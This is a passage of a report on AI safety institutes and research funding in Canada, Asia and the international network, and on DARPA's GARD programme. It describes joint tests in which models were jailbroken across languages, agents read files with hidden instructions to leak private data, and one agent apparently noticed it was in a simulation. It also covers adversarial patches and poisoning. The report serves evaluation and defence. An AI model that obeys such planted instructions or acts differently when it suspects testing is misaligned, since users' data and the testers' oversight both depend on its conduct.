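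NSF was slower, though less so than the size of its grants might suggest. It aimed to notify applicants within six months of the deadline. In the second round, the Illinois announcement came in September 2024, about eight months after the January deadline. The field changed a good deal during that wait and afterwards. The 2025 workshop discussed DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, released a year after the last proposals were due.

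A long grant gives researchers time to adapt to such changes and to train people. The Illinois team includes four doctoral students, who could not have completed their degrees on a one-year grant.

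## The Canadian institute's research programmes

Canada also relies heavily on one-year grants, although they come from a five-year federal budget. The federal government launched the Canadian institute on 12 November 2024 with an initial C$50 million. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute is part of the federal innovation department, where a dedicated office oversees the research agenda and works with foreign partners. Its role is to fund research and inform policy options, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. It has no power to regulate, so a developer can ignore its advice or refuse to let it test a model.

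Two organisations carry out most of the research. CIFAR, which already ran Canada's national AI strategy, funds investigator-led work, in which scientists propose their own projects. A statistician with an idea for measuring rare failures would apply there. The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, runs government-directed projects on cybersecurity and other priorities. A department could ask the Council to find out whether an AI agent could break into the department's network.

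The government awarded CIFAR C$27 million, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). It pays the money under a contribution agreement, a form of federal funding with conditions on how the recipient spends it. If all of it comes from the original C$50 million, that leaves the Council and the institute's own office C$23 million, an average of C$4.6 million a year. The launch announcement does not give a breakdown of this sum between the two.

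### Who directs CIFAR's programme

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a legal scholar at the Université de Montréal, have co-directed the programme since December 2024. A research council advises CIFAR on how to run it. Besides the co-directors, the council had nine members in February 2025, drawn from the National Research Council, the University of British Columbia and the country's national AI institutes, Amii (Edmonton), Mila (Montréal) and the Vector Institute (Toronto). CIFAR had advertised three of the seats. Members meet monthly by video and receive a small honorarium.

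The national institutes supply advisers, and many grant winners work at them. Mila and Vector also run their own safety projects. The institutes host most of the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts that Canada created to attract and keep leading AI scientists. Papernot and Régis both hold one.

The programme drew on the International AI Safety Report to choose its first topics. Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, led the report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks. It gave CIFAR a published basis for its choices but did not narrow them much, since CIFAR's list of concerns runs from biased algorithms and deepfakes to the loss of human control over AI. CKPGToday's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) reported that Bengio then led one of the first ten projects to win a grant, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. This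 is weak evidence of favouritism because the safety report was an international effort, but it shows how small the Canadian field is.

### The grants

CIFAR announced 24 awards between June 2025 and March 2026:

| Grant | Announced | Awards | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, first group | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | C$1m |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | C$1.4m |
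| Alignment grants | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for the first year | C$660,000 |
| Catalyst grants, second group | March 2026 | 8 | C$125,000 or more on average | Over C$1m |

The first Catalyst grants ran for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A team that hired two could spend at most C$50,000 on each, which would leave nothing for computing or travel, so the grants are best suited to testing an idea quickly. The Solution Networks are larger teams that try to turn research into something people can use. The first two work on dialect bias in AI and on protecting courts from synthetic content, such as a faked recording submitted as evidence (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*).

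The alignment grants came from the programme's only known joint call with foreign partners. Canada committed C$1 million to the UK Alignment Project and pays it through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The four first-year grants are roughly £85,000 each, near the bottom of the UK fund's range. Each winner may get a second year, but C$1 million would cover only two extensions on top of the first-year grants.

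The 24 awards total about C$4.1 million, or 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million. More than a quarter of the institute's five years had passed by then. Some delay was inevitable because CIFAR had to appoint a council and write its first call, and part of the money presumably pays for staff and events. CIFAR could still afford larger or longer grants in the remaining years.

### What the researchers are studying

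Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta wants to measure failures so rare that ordinary testing is likely to miss them. Suppose one request in a million leads a model to give a dangerous answer. A tester who tries 100,000 ordinary requests has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one failure. Statisticians in other fields have tools for this problem, but evaluators of language models seldom use them, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. One such tool is to test the risky cases more heavily and then correct for having done so. If all the failures came from a suspicious 1% of requests, one in 10,000 requests in that group would fail. A tester could expect about ten failures in 100,000 attempts, and would multiply the measured rate by 1% to estimate the rate for all requests. The method works only if the tester knows roughly where the failures are.

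Two other alignment grants also concern what training does to a model. Linglong Kong, Jiang's colleague at Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that misbehaves after release, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto will train models on simulated data from high-energy physics. Nobody fully knows what produced the text on the web, so it is hard to tell whether a language model has learned the underlying causes or a convenient shortcut. In a simulation, researchers set those causes themselves. They could choose the mass of a particle, generate thousands of collisions, and check whether the model has learned the mass. Results from physics may not carry over to language, which has no such simple set of causes.

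The second group of Catalyst projects comes mainly from the social sciences. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at Toronto are studying how chatbots affect political opinions over time. Earlier studies found that a single conversation can change what people believe, but researchers know much less about repeated conversations with the same chatbot. Sevi and Mekik will survey a nationally representative sample of voters several times and compare those who have repeated conversations with those who have one. They will also examine whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive because it is familiar or because it uses what the voter said before. This matters because a developer could limit a chatbot's memory but could hardly stop people from getting used to it.

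Michael Inzlicht, also at Toronto, is studying chatbots that sound caring when they give medical advice. He will use signal detection theory to find out when this warmth leads to worse decisions (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). The theory separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their willingness to accept advice. For example, a patient might follow eight out of ten sound recommendations from a neutral chatbot and two out of ten unsound ones. If a warmer chatbot raises those numbers to nine and six, the patient has become more willing to accept advice but worse at judging it. A study that counted only how often patients followed good advice would show an improvement.

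CIFAR has so far publicised mostly the aims of its grants. In an account of the first year, Davidson gives the number of experts, projects and dollars, and mentions a Vector study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models without reporting its findings. Davidson also describes Mila's work on safeguards for users of companion chatbots, and CIPHER, a system to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation. Most of the projects were less than eight months old at the time, so the lack of results was understandable. The first Catalyst grants were due to end around June 2026, and the findings from those projects will be a better test of the programme.

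### The government-directed projects

The National Research Council's work is harder to follow. At the institute's launch, the government said the Council would concentrate on government priorities, such as cybersecurity, and on projects with other countries' institutes. The institute's main web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, covers all of this work in one sentence. It mentions joint testing with international counterparts and guidance for developers, users and the public, but lists no individual Council project, team or budget.

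The page also mentions "in-house expertise", which suggests that the institute's own staff do some of the research, so outsiders can't easily tell the Council's work from the department's. Some secrecy is reasonable in cybersecurity, but less so in research on testing methods.

The institute's public outputs include what it called its first blog post, published on 8 July 2026, 20 months after the institute's launch. The post is about what information evaluators should share when they report on an AI system. This is useful because readers can't interpret a score without knowing how the evaluators obtained it. For example, evaluators might report that a model "completed" a hacking task whether it succeeded every time or only once in a hundred attempts.

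### New money and new tasks in 2026

In June 2026 the Government of Canada promised C$50 million to expand the institute. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives the institute three tasks: tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research and conducting "transparent evaluations" of AI models. Testing was part of the institute's mandate from the start, but the word "transparent" implies that it will publish at least some of its results.

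The promise probably adds to the 2024 budget, which would bring the total to C$100 million. The strategy refers to expansion, and the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a prepared answer for Parliament, had called the earlier C$50 million an "initial investment". But the commitment does not give a timeframe or mention the earlier sum. Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, a Canadian Press report, described the whole strategy as "light on timelines and details".

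On 3 December 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon announced another C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence. The money will pay for work on AI-enabled attacks, the security of AI agents and tools that detect threats earlier. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that the announcement came days after an apparent attack on federal systems, which affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. It is unclear whether this is part of the sum promised in June. The amount is twice what CIFAR spent on the first ten Catalyst grants, so it could pay for a substantial project but not a large permanent team.

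### Whether the budget is large enough

The original budget is C$10 million a year, which is less than the US centre's US$10 million and a small fraction of what the UK institute receives. It is enough to fund a respectable programme of university grants, but not to employ many of the engineers who test advanced models, because AI companies compete for the same people. Doubling the budget would help, but Canada would still be far behind Britain.

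Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* welcomed the institute but asked whether it would prioritise the most significant risks of next-generation systems. CIFAR's awards suggest it has spread its money widely. The two Solution Networks received about a third of the C$4.1 million, more than twice as much as the four alignment grants. There is a good argument for this, since biased software and fake evidence can already harm people, but someone who worries mainly about the loss of human control would probably prefer a different balance.

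Asked at a Montréal conference in September 2026 whether AI poses an existential risk, Solomon replied that "we take all the risks seriously" and pointed to the institute's C$50 million, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). This doesn't answer the criticism, because the size of a budget is little indication of which risks it addresses. The LawZero grant, which he announced the same day, was better evidence. If the grant counts as part of Canada's effort, the government is spending heavily on the dangers of advanced AI, but mostly outside the institute it founded to study them.

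### Dependence on an existing network

CIFAR could announce the programme's first grants less than seven months after the launch because it already knew the researchers and had experience of funding them. The disadvantage of these ties is that the same fairly small group can advise on the programme and benefit from it. Three of the four alignment grants went to holders of CIFAR chairs, and all four went to the University of Toronto or the University of Alberta.

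The second group of Catalyst grants looks more open than the first. Only two of the eight projects list a chairholder, and three list someone from a national AI institute. One team includes members of First Nations University and the Secwepemc Nation, who are working on community control of AI and data. The change of subject helps explain the difference, because this call was for social science and the humanities, while the national institutes specialise in computer science. For technical research, CIFAR will probably continue to depend on the people it already funds.

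The 2026 strategy is likely to strengthen the network. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported that it provides for about 70 more CIFAR chair appointments and C$130 million to commercialise AI research. The national institutes will therefore help launch AI companies while their researchers advise on safety. Both activities can be worthwhile, but an adviser whose institute supports a start-up has a reason to judge that start-up's products leniently.

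### Access to frontier models

When the institute opened, the government had not decided whether it would try to assess models before their release, a senior official told The Logic. Most of the leading developers are American, and Canada has less to offer them than the United States or Britain, which have larger testing teams. In the strategy, the government promised to work with these companies on cyber and national security threats. In November 2026, Canada signed an international declaration on AI safety and security, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere joined (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). This may make cooperation easier, but the institute would still need to settle with each company which models institute staff can test and when.

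Canada could learn a good deal about frontier models from Britain without testing every model itself. The two countries renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists regular exchanges on these models' capabilities, with sensitive reports shared through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance where appropriate. However, the UK institute may not be free to share everything that developers tell it, and the governments have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

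Much of CIFAR's research can go ahead without early access. Sevi and Mekik can use a chatbot already on the market, and Kong can study corrective training on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Early access matters far more for the evaluations the government has promised, because a warning that a model can help attackers is most useful before they have the model.

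## Consortia in other countries and joint tests between institutes

Canada mostly funds individual researchers, while South Korea followed the American example and founded a consortium alongside its safety institute in November 2024. Australia relies on its national science agency, and Japan and Singapore have used outside organisations' datasets in their testing. All of these countries belong to an international network whose members test AI models together, and those tests produced most of the research described below.

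### South Korea's consortium

The Korean consortium began with 24 companies, universities and research institutes. The Korea Times (2024) reported that they signed a memorandum of understanding at the institute's opening to work together on research, policy and the evaluation of AI safety. The members include the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecoms company KT and Seoul National University. Such a memorandum usually records intentions and creates few enforceable duties, so Korean members probably took on lighter obligations than Americans who sign a CRADA.

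The institute needed the help because it had few staff. ETRI, the government electronics research institute it belongs to, had lent it eight people when it opened. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported a target of 18 by the following January and about 30 eventually, along with concern that this was too few. Kim said that each company and university had presented what it could contribute, and that the institute would not regulate companies but would help them reduce risks that could hold them back abroad.

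The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* describes small projects in which consortium members work closely together, which is easier with 24 members than with the hundreds in the US consortium. Members are to follow safety research abroad and advise the government in return for policy direction. The institute calls this scheme a proposal and does not mention fees or a research budget. The Korean government has pledged $1.8 million a year for four years to research on synthetic content through the institute, but it is unclear whether consortium members receive any of it.

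The institute's early work with foreign partners includes an AI Risk Map, which it began discussing with the American think tank IST in July 2025, and a test of AI agents with Singapore in 2026. It is unclear what the Korean companies and universities contributed to either project.

### Australia, Japan and Singapore

Australia's arrangement is more like the National Research Council's role in Canada than a consortium. The government represents the country in the network, and researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, supply technical expertise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). For example, they have judged models' answers in Mandarin. CSIRO also promised A$2.2 million a year for research on the risks of synthetic content.

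For a joint test, Japan's institute translated a set of potentially harmful questions from the country's National Institute of Informatics into ten languages. Singapore's institute ran the test on Moonshot, an open-source toolkit, and added questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Borrowing a dataset is much simpler than running a consortium, because nobody has to recruit members or agree on a shared research plan. But the outside organisation has little say in how the institute uses its work.

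### The international network

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) named Germany and Italy as potential members, but neither was listed as a member in 2026.

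At the first meeting, governments and charities announced "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* gives the individual pledges:

| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | $3.8m for one financial year |
| Knight Foundation | $3m |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year for four years |
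| Australia | About $1.42m a year |
| AI Safety Fund, financed by AI developers and charities | $1m |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The total is $11.27 million with only one year of Korean and Australian money, or about $16.7 million with all four years of the Korean pledge. The funders shared a research agenda but kept control of their own money, so this was not a pooled fund like the Alignment Project. The American figure, the largest one-year pledge, also covered other AI work in countries that received US aid. The Trump administration began dismantling USAID two months later, so much of the American money may never have reached researchers.

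### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The network has published three joint testing exercises, and the last had two separate parts.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading and general knowledge | 14 in the general knowledge test |
| Second, to February 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 10 |
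| Third, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 156 per language | 9 |
| Third, July 2025: hacking | Australia, EU, UK | Two unnamed open models | 119 challenges | Not compared |

The first and simplest exercise used a mathematics test that was so easy for good models that it could no longer rank them. This made it useful for comparing the testers, since three competent teams should have obtained nearly the same score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore initially got 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, even though both had shown the model the same eight worked examples.

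The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. An answer cut off just before "42" gets no credit, and neither does "42 apples" if the software accepts only a bare number. After the teams fixed their code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, while Britain's was 94.8%. The two scores may have differed because the teams used different worked examples.

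The reading test included some questions that the passage didn't answer, to check whether the model would invent an answer. The model scored 82.7 when the Americans ran the test, 77.5 when Singapore did and 73.3 when Britain did, on a scale that compares its answers with the correct ones. The gap this time came from the instructions rather than an error. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones.

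Testers who want to know how dangerous a model could be should try hard to bring out its abilities, because an attacker will do the same, but plain instructions may better show what ordinary users will experience. A single institute could compare the two approaches by varying its own instructions, but it would have had less reason to suspect the error in Singapore's mathematics score, which looked plausible until another team got a different score.

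### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, members tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Native speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable. A third AI model judged the same answers so the institutes could find out whether a machine could replace the human judges.

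On average, the judges accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaking. In Japan's separate tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The machine judge was less reliable than its overall results suggested. Its verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in English. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people rejected 81, but the machine caught only 41 of them. An institute that relied on the machine would have reported a failure rate of about 10% instead of 20%. The real disagreement may have been larger, because the Japanese annotators could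 see the machine's verdicts. In the next exercise, the network kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet to reduce their influence, though annotators could still refer to them.

Native speakers also found faults in the questions. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. Canadian annotators pointed out that one prompt about stealing a T. S. Eliot poem didn't describe an offence in Canada, because the copyright had expired there. A model could answer such questions differently in two languages or countries and be right in both. An institute that tested only in its own language would miss these problems, and one that used machine translation without native speakers could easily mistake faults in the questions for weak safeguards.

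### Testing agents

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. In the part on fraud and data leaks, some users asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Other requests were innocent, but the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group of requests was risky because of an ordinary ambiguity, such as two contacts with the same name. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real harm.

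*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a large closed model and 23% for a smaller open one. An agent passed a harmful task by refusing it but failed an innocent one if it refused or could not work the tools, so these rates do not show that the agents behaved dangerously in most of the tests they failed. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. French annotators therefore recommended a separate pass rate for each type of task.

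An agent could also look safer because it was incompetent. Canadian annotators found that agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi but only partly completed them, because they struggled with the translated tools. The annotators expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. The agents also sometimes seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One invented a person's details for a US social security application and added a reminder to use "such simulations" responsibly.

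The differences between languages are hard to interpret because Singapore ran each task only once per model and language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way. A single attempt can also be misleading. In the hacking tests, which repeated each task ten times, the same model both succeeded and failed on about half of the 79 tasks in the easier set.

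Britain led the hacking part. European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the EU's AI Office was one of the three bodies that ran it. The agents had to find a hidden piece of text by cracking a code or breaking into a practice system. Using the same two models and two sets of tasks, the institutes changed one setting at a time:

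- **Computing allowance:** doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes.
- **Repeated attempts:** the results became more certain over the first five attempts, but another five added little.
- **Tools:** agents that lost one programming tool usually found a simple way around it, though they used far more tokens.
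- **Temperature (how random a model's output is):** one model did worse at higher settings and the other barely changed, but Seah and colleagues name different models as the sensitive one in their analysis and their summary.

These results could save testers a lot of money, at least with models of similar ability. A more capable agent might use the extra compute to solve problems that these two abandoned.

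The institutes also read the transcripts and found faults in the tests. One task's instructions gave the name of a file as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but a broken test can lead a government to underestimate a model's hacking ability and the danger it poses.

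### Limits on comparison

Only the first exercise directly compared several institutes' scores on the same test. In the second exercise and the fraud part of the third, Singapore ran the main tests and other members judged the answers. This was efficient and showed how much human and machine judges differ, but an error in Singapore's software could have affected every language. Three institutes ran the hacking tests, but Seah and colleagues combine the results instead of comparing the institutes' baseline scores. The combined results show how the settings affected the models, but not whether three teams would independently reach the same result.

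Leaving models anonymous makes outside checks harder. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't say which got which score, and the Japanese chapter uses different labels from the main text. Seah and colleagues don't name their models. Anonymity may make members more willing to publish embarrassing results, but outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly or find out whether a developer has since fixed a weakness.

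Outsiders could download all the models that the network named. More sensitive work has involved fewer governments. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, noted that the American and British institutes had tested an Anthropic model together. Developers have reason to prefer this arrangement, since sharing a model or its weaknesses with ten governments creates more opportunities for a leak. As a result, joint tests by the full network reveal little about the most advanced systems before their release.

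### A new name and the work of 2026

Hersey also questioned whether political uncertainty in the United States and Britain would hamper the network. The United States does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises, although the hacking tests used software from the US centre. The United States remained a member of the network and hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025.

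After that meeting the group was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* noted the omission. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The new name fits the joint tests, which had always been mainly about method, better than it fits the agenda of the first meeting, where most of the money announced was for reducing the harm from synthetic content.

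The members have since concentrated on guidance. Early in 2026 they published a statement of what they agreed on about evaluation and which questions remained open. NIST described the agreement as preliminary and said it reflected much of the US centre's own work, including a draft guide to automated tests. NIST also said the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members therefore have reason to check that a shared method does not simply favour American practice.

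In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that covers how to set the aims of an evaluation and choose suitable tests. In June, Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) published a smaller joint test as a follow-up to the third exercise. They studied how agents expose sensitive data during routine work, without any attacker, for instance because an agent does not realise the information is private. Two institutes can organise a study like this more easily than ten, and can concentrate on a single weakness. To find out whether the new guidance works, however, several members would need to test the same model separately and see whether their scores agree before they compare code.

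## DARPA's GARD programme: defences against manipulated inputs, tested on a shared platform

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) paid several teams to develop defences for AI systems and a separate team to build the platform for testing them. The defences had to protect systems from people who alter a model's visual or audio input so that it makes a mistake. At the launch, DARPA (2019) gave the example of self-driving software that misread an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

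### How a DARPA programme works

A DARPA programme has a fixed end date and one official who manages it. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), named Hava Siegelmann as programme manager and planned 48 months of work from December 2019. By the end of 2021 the manager was Bruce Draper, a professor who had worked on face recognition and unmanned ground vehicles, according to Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*.

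Research teams compete for DARPA awards and then work in parallel on the same problem. Intel led one GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology and described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. DARPA could fund a team one phase at a time, so a team that fell behind risked losing funding for the next phase. NIST, by contrast, cannot pay members of the US consortium for such research.

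No organisation with a contract for theory or defences could also hold the evaluation contract. DARPA expected to choose a single evaluation team to build the test platform, while a government evaluator would design and run the tests. Researchers who test their own defence have little reason to keep attacking it once it seems to work, and this rule assigned the testing to others.

DARPA set numerical goals for each phase, measuring how much of the lost accuracy a defence recovered and how that compared with an established defence. For example, if an attack cuts a model's accuracy at identifying images from 90% to 10%, an established defence might restore it to 30% and a new one to 50%. The new defence has then recovered 40 of the 80 lost percentage points, or 50% of the loss, which is twice the 20 points recovered by the established defence.

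| Phase | Length | Added difficulty | Goal for images | Goal for audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One sensor at a time | Over 30% recovered; over 1.3 times the established defence | Same as for images |
| 2 | 18 months | Several cameras or microphones; combined attacks | Over 70%; over 2 times | Over 70%; over 10 times |
| 3 | 18 months | Mixed sensors; attackers with full knowledge of the model | Over 95%; over 3 times | Over 95%; over 100 times |

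The final goals were extremely ambitious. DARPA acknowledged in the same call that the field was increasingly pessimistic, and that recent theory suggested attacks on neural networks were inevitable. The hundredfold goal was also odd, because meeting it depended partly on how badly the established defences performed. A defence can't normally recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so it can be 100 times better than an established defence only if the established one recovers 1% or less.

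### Adversarial examples and worst-case training

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. The change may be too faint for a person to notice, such as a slight shift in a photograph's colours, or obvious, such as a printed patch placed in the scene. Tests with random noise reveal little about this danger, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance.

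When GARD began, the leading defence was adversarial training, which DARPA called "the Madry defense" after the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training reduces the average error on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make within a fixed limit:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

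- **x** is an input, such as an image, and **y** is the correct answer.
- **f** is the model, and **θ** stands for the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- **δ** is the attacker's change to the input.
- **‖δ‖** is the size of that change on a chosen scale, and **ε** is the largest size allowed.
- **L** is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- **E** is the average over all the examples.

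The part in square brackets describes the attacker, who picks the permitted change that does the most damage. Training then looks for the θ that minimises this damage on average. If a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, the attacker may lighten or darken each pixel by up to 3% of the range. A model that withstands the worst such change withstands all of them, however the attacker finds them. In practice, developers have to search for the worst change and may miss it, so the training does not guarantee this protection.

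DARPA saw two drawbacks in this training. It is slow, because the search has to run repeatedly, and it protects only against changes that are small on the chosen scale. A sticker leaves most of a picture unchanged but may turn white pixels black, a change of 1, which is over 30 times the limit in the example. DARPA therefore asked for defences against whole classes of attack and refused to fund work on stopping only one attack.

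### Theory, defences and evaluation

The theory teams studied why models are vulnerable and how much computing power a defence needs. DARPA judged them largely on publishable papers, a much less demanding standard than the numerical goals. It wanted theory because earlier defences had been reactive. Someone would publish an attack, someone else would block it, and a new attack would soon get through.

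Defence teams had to protect systems that use still images and either audio or video. They could choose to defend against attacks on a finished model or against poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Text was optional. This was reasonable in 2019, when the military was mainly concerned with cameras and other sensors, though it seems surprising today.

The evaluation team had to reproduce attacks by attackers with different levels of knowledge about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and in a blind attack, the attacker can do neither. DARPA also required at least one test in the physical world in each phase.

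All of these tests used published attacks. The evaluation team could adapt them and add new ones as they appeared, but DARPA did not allow the research teams to invent their own. This kept the programme focused on defence and avoided paying people to develop new attacks. However, a defence could withstand every published attack and still fail against a new one.

### What the shared tools do

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released a set of tools from researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google.

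Armory, the test platform, tests a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, which researchers can repeat or modify. Two teams that use the same scenario can compare their results directly. In the institutes' first joint exercise, by contrast, Singapore's mathematics score differed from the American one because the two teams used different settings.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a code library that supplies many of Armory's attacks. Developers can also use it on their own models without Armory. It covers altered inputs and poisoned data, as well as attempts to copy a model or extract information from it, which GARD did not study. ART existed before GARD, and GARD's researchers added datasets and evaluation methods to it.

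*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each designed to make an object detector report something that isn't there, such as a bottle or a person. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places, at various distances and angles. The researchers tested one widely used detector on patches designed to fool it. It reported the intended object 50% of the time when the patches were pasted into images digitally, but 17% of the time in the photographs. Digital tests can therefore exaggerate the danger of a printed patch, though the detector still reported some false object in 43% of the photographs.

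Google contributed a collection of defences with known faults so that researchers could practise finding the faults. This was sensible, because many published defences had failed after their inventors tested them badly.

### One defence under test

DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's public page, lists these tools but gives no scores against the goals. The available results come mainly from the teams' own papers. One is Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, who worked at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland with GARD funding. Their defence removes a patch before the object detector sees the picture:

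1. A small model marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch.
2. An algorithm extends the marked area to cover the whole square.
3. The system blacks out the square and passes the picture to the detector.

The researchers proved that the blacked-out area will cover the entire patch if the first marking is accurate enough. But an attacker can try to fool the marking model too, so they trained it against attacks on itself, using a version of the worst-case objective above. This training accounted for most of the benefit. On everyday photographs with a large patch, it raised the detector's score from 18.7 to 40.5. Covering the whole square raised the score further, to 44.0.

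They tested the defence on 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and 1,000 overhead images from the xView dataset, for which Armory supplied the detector. The attacker knew how the defence worked and could make any change within one randomly placed square of 100 by 100 pixels in each image. Scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the right objects and reports fewer false ones.

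| Images | Condition | No defence | Adversarial training | Segment and Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | No attack | 49.0 | 40.2 | 49.0 |
| COCO | Attack | 14.4 | 18.6 | 44.0 |
| xView | No attack | 27.2 | 22.2 | 27.2 |
| xView | Attack | 5.3 | 7.2 | 22.1 |

Adversarial training lowered the detector's average precision by nearly nine points on ordinary COCO photographs and raised it by only about four under attack. Segment and Complete did not lower precision on ordinary images, and it recovered about 86% of the precision lost to attacks on COCO and 77% on xView. If average precision is a fair substitute for DARPA's accuracy measure, Segment and Complete met the Phase 2 goals for images but fell short of the 95% required in Phase 3.

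The evidence for printed patches was weaker. In a test on only 138 of the APRICOT photographs, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 successful attacks to three.

### What independent testers found

Researchers' tests of their own defences could be misleading. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, all of which had passed their inventors' tests. The team looked for weaknesses in each defence's paper and code, designed an attack specifically for that defence, and got past all thirteen. They argued that any claim of robustness needs a strong test of this kind, but did not conclude that the ideas behind the defences were worthless.

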